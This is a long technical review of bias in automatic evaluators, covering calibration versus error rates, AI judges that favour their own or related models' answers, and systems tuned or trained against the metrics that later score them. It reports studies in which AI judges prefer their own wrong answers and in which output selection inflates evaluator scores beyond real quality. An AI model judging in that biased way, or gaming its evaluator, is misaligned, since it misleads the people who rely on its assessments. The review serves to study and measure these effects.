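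XCOMET reversed the order of some raw averages, and noise does not explain this. Under the straight-line assumption, equal error rates would keep the average scores in the true order, apart from sampling error. XCOMET gave its lowest average, 0.820, to ONLINE-M, which people ranked 12th of 15, and gave 0.831 to NLLB-Greedy, which people ranked last. The human ratings of the two differ by 1.14 points, so noise would make NLLB-Greedy's ED about 0.66 higher than ONLINE-M's. The actual difference is 1.47, and the excess of 0.81 is larger than anything in the check with random halves, which suggests that XCOMET's error rates differ between these two systems. ONLINE-M's ED is positive, which would normally mean that the metric overrates it, but XCOMET ranked it three places too low.

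A low SysDep is equally hard to interpret. If noise were the only cause, GEMBA-MQM's SysDep of 1.58 would require a correlation of about 0.80, well above the 0.65 that von Däniken and colleagues call very high for XCOMET. GEMBA-MQM may instead resemble the invented judge with a SysDep of zero, and give better systems' outputs higher scores than their quality justifies.

### Which property carries over to a new system

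Von Däniken and colleagues took their derivation from Wu and Resnick (2024). *Calibrate-Extrapolate* estimates what share of online comments is toxic. People label comments from one period, a classifier scores all comments from later periods, and the researchers have to assume that some relationship between scores and toxicity stayed the same. They can assume a stable calibration curve, in which comments with a given score always have the same chance of being toxic. Or they can assume stable class-conditional densities, in which toxic comments always have the same distribution of scores, and so do harmless ones. When applied to systems instead of periods, these assumptions become equal calibration and equal error rates, respectively.

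Which assumption is reasonable depends on how the data arise. A buyer's opinion of a product produces the text of the review, so reviews from satisfied buyers should look similar from one period to the next, and so should their scores. When the label is instead whether other people find the review helpful, the text produces the label. Wu and Resnick show that even this does not guarantee a stable calibration curve. Two kinds of text can get the same score but differ in true quality, and if their proportions change, the average quality of texts with that score changes too.

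Choosing the wrong assumption can produce large errors. In one simulation, the share of positive items rose from 20 to 60 per cent while the class-conditional densities stayed fixed. With a weak classifier, the method that assumed fixed densities estimated 60.5 per cent, and the method that assumed a fixed calibration curve estimated 23.9. In another simulation, the calibration curve was fixed and the true share was 33.4 per cent. The calibration method estimated 33.3 per cent, and the densities method estimated 98.0. The errors were smaller with a strong classifier, where the wrong assumption gave 52.6 per cent instead of 60.0 in the first setting, and 63.1 instead of 59.7 in a version of the second.

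The choice of method can also change a ranking. Wu and Resnick applied both methods to comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using 3,460 labelled comments from August 2021 as the base. Their estimates for the end of 2022 ranked Twitter as more toxic than Reddit when they held the calibration curve fixed, but less toxic when they held the densities fixed.

Researchers who work on AI judges have made opposite choices. SysDep treats equal calibration as the ideal. Lee and colleagues instead assume that a verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. They use Bayes' rule to show that the probability that a passed answer is correct must then change with the system's accuracy. Their correction formula stays unbiased when accuracy changes, while methods that carry over this probability from one system to another do not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same advantage in tests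 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, although its own method, based on a calibration curve, was about three times as accurate when the share of good outputs did not change.

AI outputs do not clearly fit either causal story. An answer's text determines whether it is correct, which suggests a stable calibration curve, but two systems with different styles can get the same score in different ways. Wu and Resnick recommend labelling a second sample from a new dataset and checking which property held. For an evaluator, this means labelling outputs from systems that clearly differ in quality, since both properties can hold when systems are equally good.

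### Unequal error rates without favouritism

Even a clear difference in sensitivity does not prove that an evaluator responds to who wrote the output. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have long faced a version of this problem. A test has measurement invariance, the counterpart of equal error rates, if a person's score depends on the ability being tested and not on the person's group. It has prediction invariance, the counterpart of equal calibration, if a given score predicts the same later performance in every group. If groups differ in average ability, an imperfect test that has one will generally lack the other, though many researchers once treated the two as nearly the same.

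Ability is a matter of degree, and so is the quality of most AI outputs. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* (Borsboom and colleagues, 2008) examines what happens when people apply a pass mark to a test of ability. Even if the test is measurement invariant, its sensitivity is higher in the group with more ability, and its specificity is higher in the group with less. Heesen and Romeijn (2023) later corrected and generalised these results in *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited*.

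Suppose a judge passes 98 per cent of excellent answers and 80 per cent of adequate ones, whichever system wrote them, and human raters count both kinds as good. If three quarters of one system's good answers are excellent, the judge's sensitivity on that system is 0.935. If only a quarter of another system's good answers are excellent, it is 0.845. The judge treats each grade the same way for both systems, but its sensitivity differs because the systems' good answers contain different mixes of the two grades. The definition of equal error rates therefore refers to the same true quality, not just the same side of a pass mark.

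Like the pooled curve, a common psychometric method for estimating a person's ability from test answers draws uncertain estimates towards an average. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* finds that these estimates can differ unfairly between groups even when every question on the test is invariant.

Differences between tasks can have a similar effect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compares successive versions of coding agents, which are AI systems that do programming work. If a new version starts to solve tasks whose solutions are hard to recognise, a judge's overall sensitivity on that version falls, even if the judge is equally accurate on both versions within each task. Opposite errors on different tasks can also cancel out and leave the overall rates equal. Li therefore tested for differences within tasks, using 35 public agent submissions and 250 software issues for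 which automated tests determine whether a fix works. All three judges in that test showed such differences, so the mix of tasks was not the only cause.

### Ranking systems and interpreting single scores

For rankings, the error rates matter most. Epidemiologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, because a disease test can also have different error rates in the groups they compare. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes non-differential from differential misclassification. In non-differential misclassification, errors are equally likely in both groups, which usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. In differential misclassification, errors are more likely in one group, which can bias the result in either direction.

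Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show that a small difference in a test's sensitivity between groups can bias the results, even if the test never gives a false positive. When sensitivity was 97.5 per cent in the vaccinated group and 92.5 per cent in the unvaccinated group, the estimated odds ratio was typically 9 per cent too high, which made the vaccine look less effective. With the two sensitivities swapped, it was 4 per cent too low.

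Li writes the same result for two versions of an AI system. Let J be the judge's Youden index on the old version:

judged gap = J × true gap + δ

Here δ is the change in sensitivity multiplied by the new version's accuracy, plus the change in the rate of wrongly passed outputs multiplied by the share of its outputs that are bad. If the error rates are equal, δ is zero and the pass rates rank the two versions correctly for any positive J. Otherwise, the ranking reverses if δ has the opposite sign to the true accuracy gap and is larger in size than J times that gap. Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on the old version. If sensitivity falls to 0.85 on the new version and specificity stays the same, the new version's pass rate is 68.75 per cent, slightly below the old version's 69 per cent, even though the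 new version is more accurate.

Crayton (*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 2026) measured how unequal error rates distort a comparison between prompts rather than systems. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims in AI models' answers 9.3 percentage points more often after a prompt that expressed confidence in the models' knowledge than after a neutral one. On the same answers, the reference rater's results differed by only 2.3 points. That rater was itself an AI model, so the gap shows that the two evaluators disagreed but does not prove that the scorer was wrong.

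Equal calibration would also keep pass rates in the right order, but a judge can achieve it only by making different errors on better and worse systems. Judges therefore normally lack it when quality varies, and a positive SysDep alone is weak evidence that a ranking is wrong. When people rate systems as equally good, the noise effect disappears, and a difference in ED points to unequal error rates. ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y, whose human ratings differ by less than 0.01, have XCOMET EDs of −0.03 and +0.31. This gap in ED is small enough to be chance, since values within single systems reach 0.68.

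Calibration matters most to someone who has to act on a single score. If a company publishes every answer its judge passes, one in 19 of the published answers from system A will be bad, compared with one in four from system B, although the judge's error rates are the same on both. To know how often a passed answer is bad, the company needs either labelled outputs from its own system, or the judge's error rates and a good estimate of that system's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that error rates measured on other systems can be used only if they also hold for the system being evaluated.

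## Judges that favour their own model or its relatives

Error rates estimated on other systems are especially doubtful when a judge grades its own model's outputs, such as when a company uses its best model to compare itself with a rival's. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, usually from the same developer.

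### When the judge's own output is better

The simplest test for self-preference counts how often a judge chooses its own output over another model's. A high count does not by itself show bias, because the judge's output may be better. If a model solves most of the problems that its rival gets wrong, even a perfect judge built on that model will usually choose its own answers. The test therefore also needs a separate measure of quality.

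Even with such a measure, an uncertain judge can look biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the gap between a judge's votes for itself and its true wins into two parts. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own output is better. Let h be the probability that the judge votes for its own output when that output is worse, and l the probability when it is better. Then

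bias = (1 − w) × h − w × (1 − l)

The first part of the formula is the credit the judge's model gets for worse outputs, and the second is the credit it misses for better ones. A judge that flips a coin has no preference, and its h and l are both 0.5. If its own outputs are better in 30 per cent of comparisons, the formula gives 0.70 × 0.5 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.20, an apparent self-preference of 20 points. If they are better in 70 per cent, the result is −0.20. Both results come from noise alone, which pulls scores towards the average. The same effect gives a noisy metric a high SysDep.

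### Comparing the judge with other raters

One solution is to have other raters score the same outputs. Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality. Their DBG score is the score a judge gives its own responses minus the gold judgment of those responses. When Roytburg and colleagues reused the data, the gold judgments came from a majority vote of three AI models that were not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

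Under the DBG score, a judge no longer looks biased just because its own responses are good, but it can still look biased because it is guessing, as the coin example shows. With numerical grades, a judge may also look biased because it grades every model more generously than the other raters do. Gold judgments from AI models may contain biases too, although a model outside the comparison has no output of its own to favour.

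Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with generosity by looking at how a judge scores all models, including its own. They fit a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + b × human rating + g (if the output is the judge's own) + f (if it comes from a relative)

Here a measures how generous the judge is overall, and b measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. Self-preference is g, the extra score the judge gives its own outputs at the same human rating, and f is the extra score it gives its relatives' outputs. In one simulation, a is zero, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people rate two outputs at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

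The study applied the method to 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts. Nine models answered each prompt and graded all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people rated each answer on the same qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored its own answers too low.

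The regression relies on human ratings that measure quality accurately. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly and has no bias, but the human ratings contain random error. If r is the share of the variation in human ratings that reflects real quality, the regression will report

g = (1 − r) × (average quality of the judge's own outputs − average quality of the others)

A strong model would then seem to favour itself and a weak one to underrate itself. The human raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha can be low when most ratings are alike, and all three raters gave the same rating in 81 per cent of cases. If we still take 0.28 as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54, and nearly half of a model's real lead in quality would appear as self-preference.

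Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest of the nine models, and Llama 3 8B was one of the smallest. GPT-3.5 Turbo does not fit, because it was an older, weaker model that also overrated its own answers. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that judges differ in self-preference, but the size of each judge's preference is less certain.

### Questions with verifiable answers

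Mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks avoid much of this difficulty, because a program can check which answers are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models as judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, from small open models to GPT-4o. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if it chose a different winner each time.

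Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), 0.71 on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and 0.90 on MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Stronger models also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. In comparisons with exactly one correct answer, when the two strongest judges chose their own answer, they were right over 95 per cent of the time on MATH500 and between 81 and 89 per cent of the time on the other two tests.

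These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because a model can reach a high one without comparing the answers. If a model has the correct answer in 90 of 100 such comparisons and always votes for itself, it will be right in 90 per cent of the cases in which it chose itself.

Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right are more informative. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the 11 models, chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time on MATH500 and 73 per cent on MMLU. Across all comparisons, it chose its own answer only 55 per cent of the time on MATH500 and 52 per cent on MMLU. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues call a judge's preference for its own wrong answer over a right one "harmful self-preference". They found that it generally increased with a model's accuracy, although the relationship was weaker for programming.

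But these cases are also unusually hard for the judge, since they include only questions that its own model answered incorrectly. A model that gets a problem wrong will probably also misjudge other answers to it. It might vote for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, because that answer matches its own mistaken solution. The 86 per cent therefore includes ordinary errors of judgment as well as any preference for the model's own text.

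### A control with other models' wrong answers

To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the same question and better answer, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On subjective tasks, they used another answer that the reference raters had also marked as worse. If the judge votes for these substitutes as often as it voted for its own answers, its original votes don't show self-preference. They measure self-preference as how much more often the judge votes for its own answers than for the substitutes.

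They reproduced four earlier sets of experiments with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51 per cent of the original findings remained statistically significant. On average, the votes for substitutes accounted for 89.6 per cent of what the original method had measured as self-preference. The table shows how much the results vary. The first two columns of figures give the judge's average probability of voting for the worse answer.

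| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Others' worse answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
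| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The 89.6 per cent figure understates the remaining effect for some judges. It is a share of the total probability that a judge votes for its own worse answer, which would be 50 per cent even if the judge chose at random. It is also an average, so judges that underrate their own answers offset judges that overrate them. On MATH500, the average reduction across 11 judges was 98.8 per cent, but Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points. That estimate comes from only 20 questions, but the model had a similar excess on 50 MMLU questions.

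The control changed which judges looked most biased. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own wrong answers, but it had the largest excess after Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for substitutes. Bigger models still tended to have a larger excess. On MMLU, the excess rose from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19.3 for the largest.

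The substitutes could have been easier or harder to reject than the judge's own answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore checked which models supplied them, and found that strong judges usually had substitutes from strong models. They also repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so the excess does not come only from judges agreeing with their own wrong answers. It could still come from the way the answers are written. The substitutes also seem to include answers from the judge's relatives. If so, the control would remove some family preference along with the noise, and the excess would underestimate how much a judge favours itself over unrelated models.

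The control also raises doubts about a proposed remedy. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using substitutes as a baseline, found that step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases, but the excess over that baseline often increased for Qwen models and on MMLU. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without making it treat its own answers the same as others' answers.

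### Pairs of equal quality

Most uses of AI judges involve open-ended answers with no checkable solution. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of such answers that are about equally good. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

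Each model then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. The researchers counted how often it chose that answer and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include its answers, to remove the effects of position and general style preferences. They also excluded models that could not recognise large differences in quality, because a judge that guesses at random would look impartial.

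Strong models were often no less biased than weak ones, and several of the most capable judges clearly favoured their own answers. Asking the judge to compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced measured self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average.

The method's weak point is how it decides that two answers are equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the threshold for counting two answers as equal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the method on 79.8 per cent of pairs. Yang and colleagues chose hard cases for this check, and compared the result with the roughly 81 per cent agreement between people on MT-Bench.

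These errors may make strong models look more biased than they are. When two answers get the same imprecise score, the stronger model's answer is probably somewhat better, and a strong judge that detects the difference will correctly choose its own answer. The baseline comes from other models' answers, so it does not fully remove this effect. Roytburg and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that stronger judges favour themselves more, because they also found this on tasks with verifiable answers.

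### Recognition or familiar text

None of these methods explains why a judge would favour its own text. Judges normally aren't told which model wrote an answer, so they would need some clue in the text itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) proposed that models recognise their own writing and score it higher as a result.

Researchers used summaries of news articles to test whether a model's ability to recognise its own writing is linked to its preference for that writing. According to a forum post about the study, they measured recognition by asking a model whether it had written a summary and recording the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They measured preference by asking the model to score the summary from one to five and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Without special training, GPT-4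 and Llama 2 distinguished their own summaries from those by people and other models better than chance. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at this, self-preference changed roughly linearly with recognition.

This was the strongest early evidence for a causal link, because the researchers changed recognition directly instead of only observing it. But training a model to recognise its own text may also change how it responds to the features that make the text recognisable.

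Later results weaken the original case. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with their control and found no positive excess for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on either of the two news datasets. Both judges voted for their own worse summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. These negative values should be read with some caution because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 favours summaries by its older relatives, the ones it still marked as worse would be unusually poor, and a judge would have good reason to reject them. Even so, the result does not support the view that these judges favour their own summaries.

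Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a different explanation, in which judges favour text that is familiar to them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a language model. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word or word fragment, then

perplexity = exp(− average of log p)

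Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and more predictable text has a lower value. Language models write by choosing words that they give high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

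If recognition is the cause, a judge should favour only text that it identifies as its own. If familiarity is the cause, it should also favour relatives with a similar style and any other model that writes predictably, such as one trained on the judge's outputs. The finding that predictable text gets higher scores regardless of its author supports familiarity. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues identify style and training data as factors that influence self-preference and can help to reduce it, which also supports familiarity. Neither finding rules out some additional effect of recognition.

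An experiment from June 2026 tested whether models defend their own drafts. A model wrote a text that broke one of its instructions, and a program confirmed that the text broke the instruction and that a proposed edit would fix it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either in the same conversation, as the author, or in a new one that presented the draft neutrally. Across 85 comparisons with models from four families, the rejection rates differed by −5.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7. The experiment found no self-preference, but it was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points.

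This result is evidence against a strong effect from a model knowing that it wrote the draft. It is weaker evidence on whether models favour familiar text, because the draft would be just as familiar to the model in a fresh conversation. Accepting a correction also differs from choosing between two complete answers, and style may matter less when a program can verify the correction.

### Related models

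There is less evidence that judges favour related models. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance on auditing AI judges includes the risk that they score related models higher. This warning is a reason to test for the effect, but it provides no estimate of its size.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both themselves and other models from their own families. The study included only two GPT models, so the estimate for that family depends on how GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each other. A shared habit, such as a preferred length or layout, could produce this result without any general preference for relatives.

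Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters, had them write stories and then used them as judges. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a family also did not help a judge recognise the character of a story's author. This fits poorly with the idea that judges favour relatives because they recognise them, although scoring fiction may differ from scoring factual answers.

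Family preference is also easy to confuse with shared mistakes. A judge and a related model may get the same question wrong in the same way, and the judge will then mark the related model's answer correct. Both problems inflate the related model's score, but rewriting its answers in a different style would remove only the inflation caused by a preference for familiar writing.

### How large the effect is

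The largest headline figure comes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans do. This increase is relative, so if people chose a model's response in 40 per cent of comparisons, a model with this tendency would choose its own response in 68 per cent.

The comparison with human votes is useful because it covers ordinary requests, for which people's preferences matter more than a fixed answer. But self-preference is only one possible cause of a gap between judges and people. Judges may weigh accuracy, length or layout differently from voters, and a model's own answers are likely to have the qualities it favours as a judge. Ties could also account for part of the gap, as they may for COMET-22. Suppose people compare a judge's responses with those of an equally good model, call 30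 per cent of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly. An impartial judge that never returns a tie will then choose its own responses 43 per cent more often than people do (50 per cent of the time rather than 35).

Many of these comparisons are also difficult. Arena notes that often neither response is clearly better, and that AI judges struggle in such cases. Its own automatic evaluator, trained on millions of human votes, predicted people's preferences 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge that often disagrees with people about all models will also disagree with them about its own. To isolate self-preference, we would need to compare the 70 per cent with how often the same judges overrate other models' responses.

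The clearest evidence of self-preference therefore comes from the tests with substitute answers, for larger open models on factual multiple-choice questions and for several models on open-ended instructions. On the open-ended instructions, the excess was often between 10 and 23 points. On mathematics, most judges showed no significant excess, and for GPT models judging news summaries the difference was negative. Most of these models date from 2024, so the size of these differences may not apply to current judges.

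An excess of 20 points raises a model's win rate by less than 20 points, because it applies only when the model's answer is worse. If that happens in 30 per cent of comparisons, the model gains 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. If the two models are equally good, it happens in half of all comparisons with a clear winner, and the gain is 10 points. Any extra votes for the judge's better answers would add to this gain, but the tests with substitutes measured only worse answers.

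Ten points would be enough to reverse many close comparisons, but the effect varies too much to correct by subtracting a standard amount from every judge's score for its own model. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave its own wrong answers an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU and none on MATH500, so a correction based on the first test would unfairly penalise it on the second.

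## Systems trained or tuned against the evaluator

An evaluator can also overrate a system from a different model family if developers used that evaluator to build the system. Developers use automated evaluators to filter training data, to pick the best of several candidate outputs and to supply the reward in training. When the same evaluator or a similar one then scores the finished system, it tends to exaggerate the improvement, which gives the system an unfair advantage over competitors built without that evaluator.

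### How selection favours the evaluator's errors

Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality of an output plus a random error. For each prompt, a system writes n candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so the selected outputs tend to be both better than average and overrated. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this overrating.

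If quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_e, then

average rise in score = c_n × √(σ_Q² + σ_e²)

share of the rise that is real = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_e²)

Here c_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.87 for 20 candidates. If both standard deviations are one point, choosing the best of 20 raises the average score by 2.64 points but true quality by only 1.32. Suppose a rival starts from the same level and gains 2 points of true quality through better training. Its score rises by only 2 points, so the evaluator ranks the better system lower, a sign error caused by selection alone.

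The share of the rise in score that is real equals the squared correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same prompt. At a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of the rise would be real. This correlation is usually lower than one calculated over outputs from many systems, because the candidates come from one system and often differ little in quality.

In this simple model, selection makes error rates unequal but does not change calibration. Selected outputs get higher scores than unselected outputs of the same quality. But a candidate with a score of 3 has the same expected quality whether or not it beat 19 others, so SysDep between the system with selection and the same system without it would be zero. The raw scores would still show twice the true improvement.

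### Translations chosen by a metric

Machine translation offers a direct test, because many systems use a metric to choose their output. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the system samples many candidate translations of a sentence. A metric scores each candidate against all the others, as if they were reference translations, and the system outputs the one with the best average score. Quality estimation reranking is simpler. It scores each candidate with a metric that needs no reference, and outputs the one with the best score. The usual alternative is greedy decoding, which builds a single translation by always adding the most probable next word or word fragment.

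Developers knew not to evaluate such a system with the metric it had used, but some assumed that a different metric would be safe. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this assumption with 128 candidate translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. Choosing translations with an earlier version of Google's MetricX lowered that metric's average error score from 1.58 to 0.66 across 14 language pairs. The score from XCOMET-XXL, a large version of XCOMET that was not used to choose them, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5.

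Human raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, with the same person rating every version of a passage. Translations chosen with a single metric were generally not rated better than those from greedy decoding, and for some combinations of metric and language pair they were rated significantly worse. One of these was MetricX on Chinese–English, where scores from other neural metrics had improved significantly.

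The types of error help explain the disagreement. In Chinese–English user reviews, selecting translations with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per passage but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a seller says an order has not shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller has run out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because MetricX compares candidates only with each other, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many candidates share can score highest.

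Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came mainly from fluency, which newer language models already handle well. Their results show that agreement from a second neural metric is not enough to confirm an improvement. However, they tested only one translation model and used a single rater per passage, so they cannot rule out that choosing translations by a metric sometimes helps.

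Word-based metrics instead underrated the system. The score from chrF, which counts shared character sequences, fell from 57.2 to 50.3 when MetricX was used to choose the translations, a much clearer decline than people reported overall. A developer who switched from a neural metric to chrF could therefore go from overrating the system to underrating it.

Kovacs and colleagues had more success with a group of metrics. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and took the candidate with the best average rank. People rated the translations from one such ensemble significantly better than greedy ones, probably because the metrics make different errors and few bad translations score well on all of them. The researchers leave open the problem of how to score the ensemble's translations.

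### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when developers tune and evaluate a system with the same or related metrics. They compared using metrics to choose a system's training data with using them to choose its final output.

In one experiment, Gemma 2B, a small language model, was trained on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. The examples were either chosen at random or were those scored highest by one of three metrics. For English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that same metric. Filtered data still led to better scores than random data on most metrics, including in most of the word-based results. Filtering therefore probably improved the model, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

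Choosing the final output caused larger disagreements. The table shows English–Chinese scores for the translation model Tower-v2-7B, with 20 candidates per sentence. BLEURT, like COMET, is a learned metric.

| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

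COMET and BLEURT scores each rose sharply when that metric chose the translations and fell slightly when the other did. This disagreement at least warns the developer that something is wrong. In the other three language pairs, every pair of neural metrics agreed that the system had improved, so there was no warning. The same disagreement appeared with AI judges. When Prometheus 2, an open AI judge, chose Chinese–English translations, its own average grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

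The effect also appeared in a real competition. At WMT 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. Pombal and colleagues used this case to test possible remedies. For each pairing of Tower-v2 with a rival, they compared the confidence that one system was better based on the metric with the confidence based on human ratings. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is 1 when the two are always equal.

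COMET's accuracy was 0.828, even though it was used to choose Tower's output. Switching metrics or averaging several did not help: XCOMET scored 0.820, MetricX 0.822, and AutoRank, the type of ensemble used for the contest's automatic ranking, 0.820. When Tower was compared with strong rivals such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, COMET's accuracy dropped to 0.678, and the three alternatives did slightly worse. Close contests are hard for any metric, so tuning probably explains only part of this drop.

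Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. It uses translations made without COMET's help to estimate how COMET's scores relate to those of other metrics. It then uses the other metrics to predict the score COMET would have given the tuned system if COMET had not been used to choose the output. The main version reached 0.828 on all pairs, level with uncorrected COMET, and 0.685 against strong rivals, a gain of less than 0.01. Another version reached 0.866 on all pairs, but it was the best of 18 tested on the same data, so that figure is probably too high. The correction also relies on other metrics that the tuning has biased to some extent.

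Kocmi and colleagues, organisers of the WMT 2025 contest, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use MBR decoding or quality estimation reranking.

### Training on the judge's own writing

A developer can tune a system to an AI judge without using the judge's scores. Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a related one later judges the student, it may give higher scores for habits the student copied. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage in their 2025 paper of the same name.

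In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each set of answers, and did the same with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The three models that wrote the answers judged the trained models against each other on two sets of chat questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The judges sometimes disagreed about which student was better. On AlpacaEval, the Mistral student trained by GPT-4o beat the one trained by Gemini in 55.1 per cent of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8 per cent when Gemini judged. The researchers measure such differences with a preference leakage score. For each student, they calculate how far its win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across the two judges, as a percentage of that average. GPT-4o's student has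 a win rate of 55.1 per cent against an average of 45.95, an excess of 19.9 per cent. The excess for Gemini's student is 16.9 per cent. The leakage score is the average of these two excesses, 18.4 per cent.

The next table shows how the score depends on the relationship between judge and student. The figures are for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over both question sets.

| Link between judge and student | Leakage score |
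|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers for training | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

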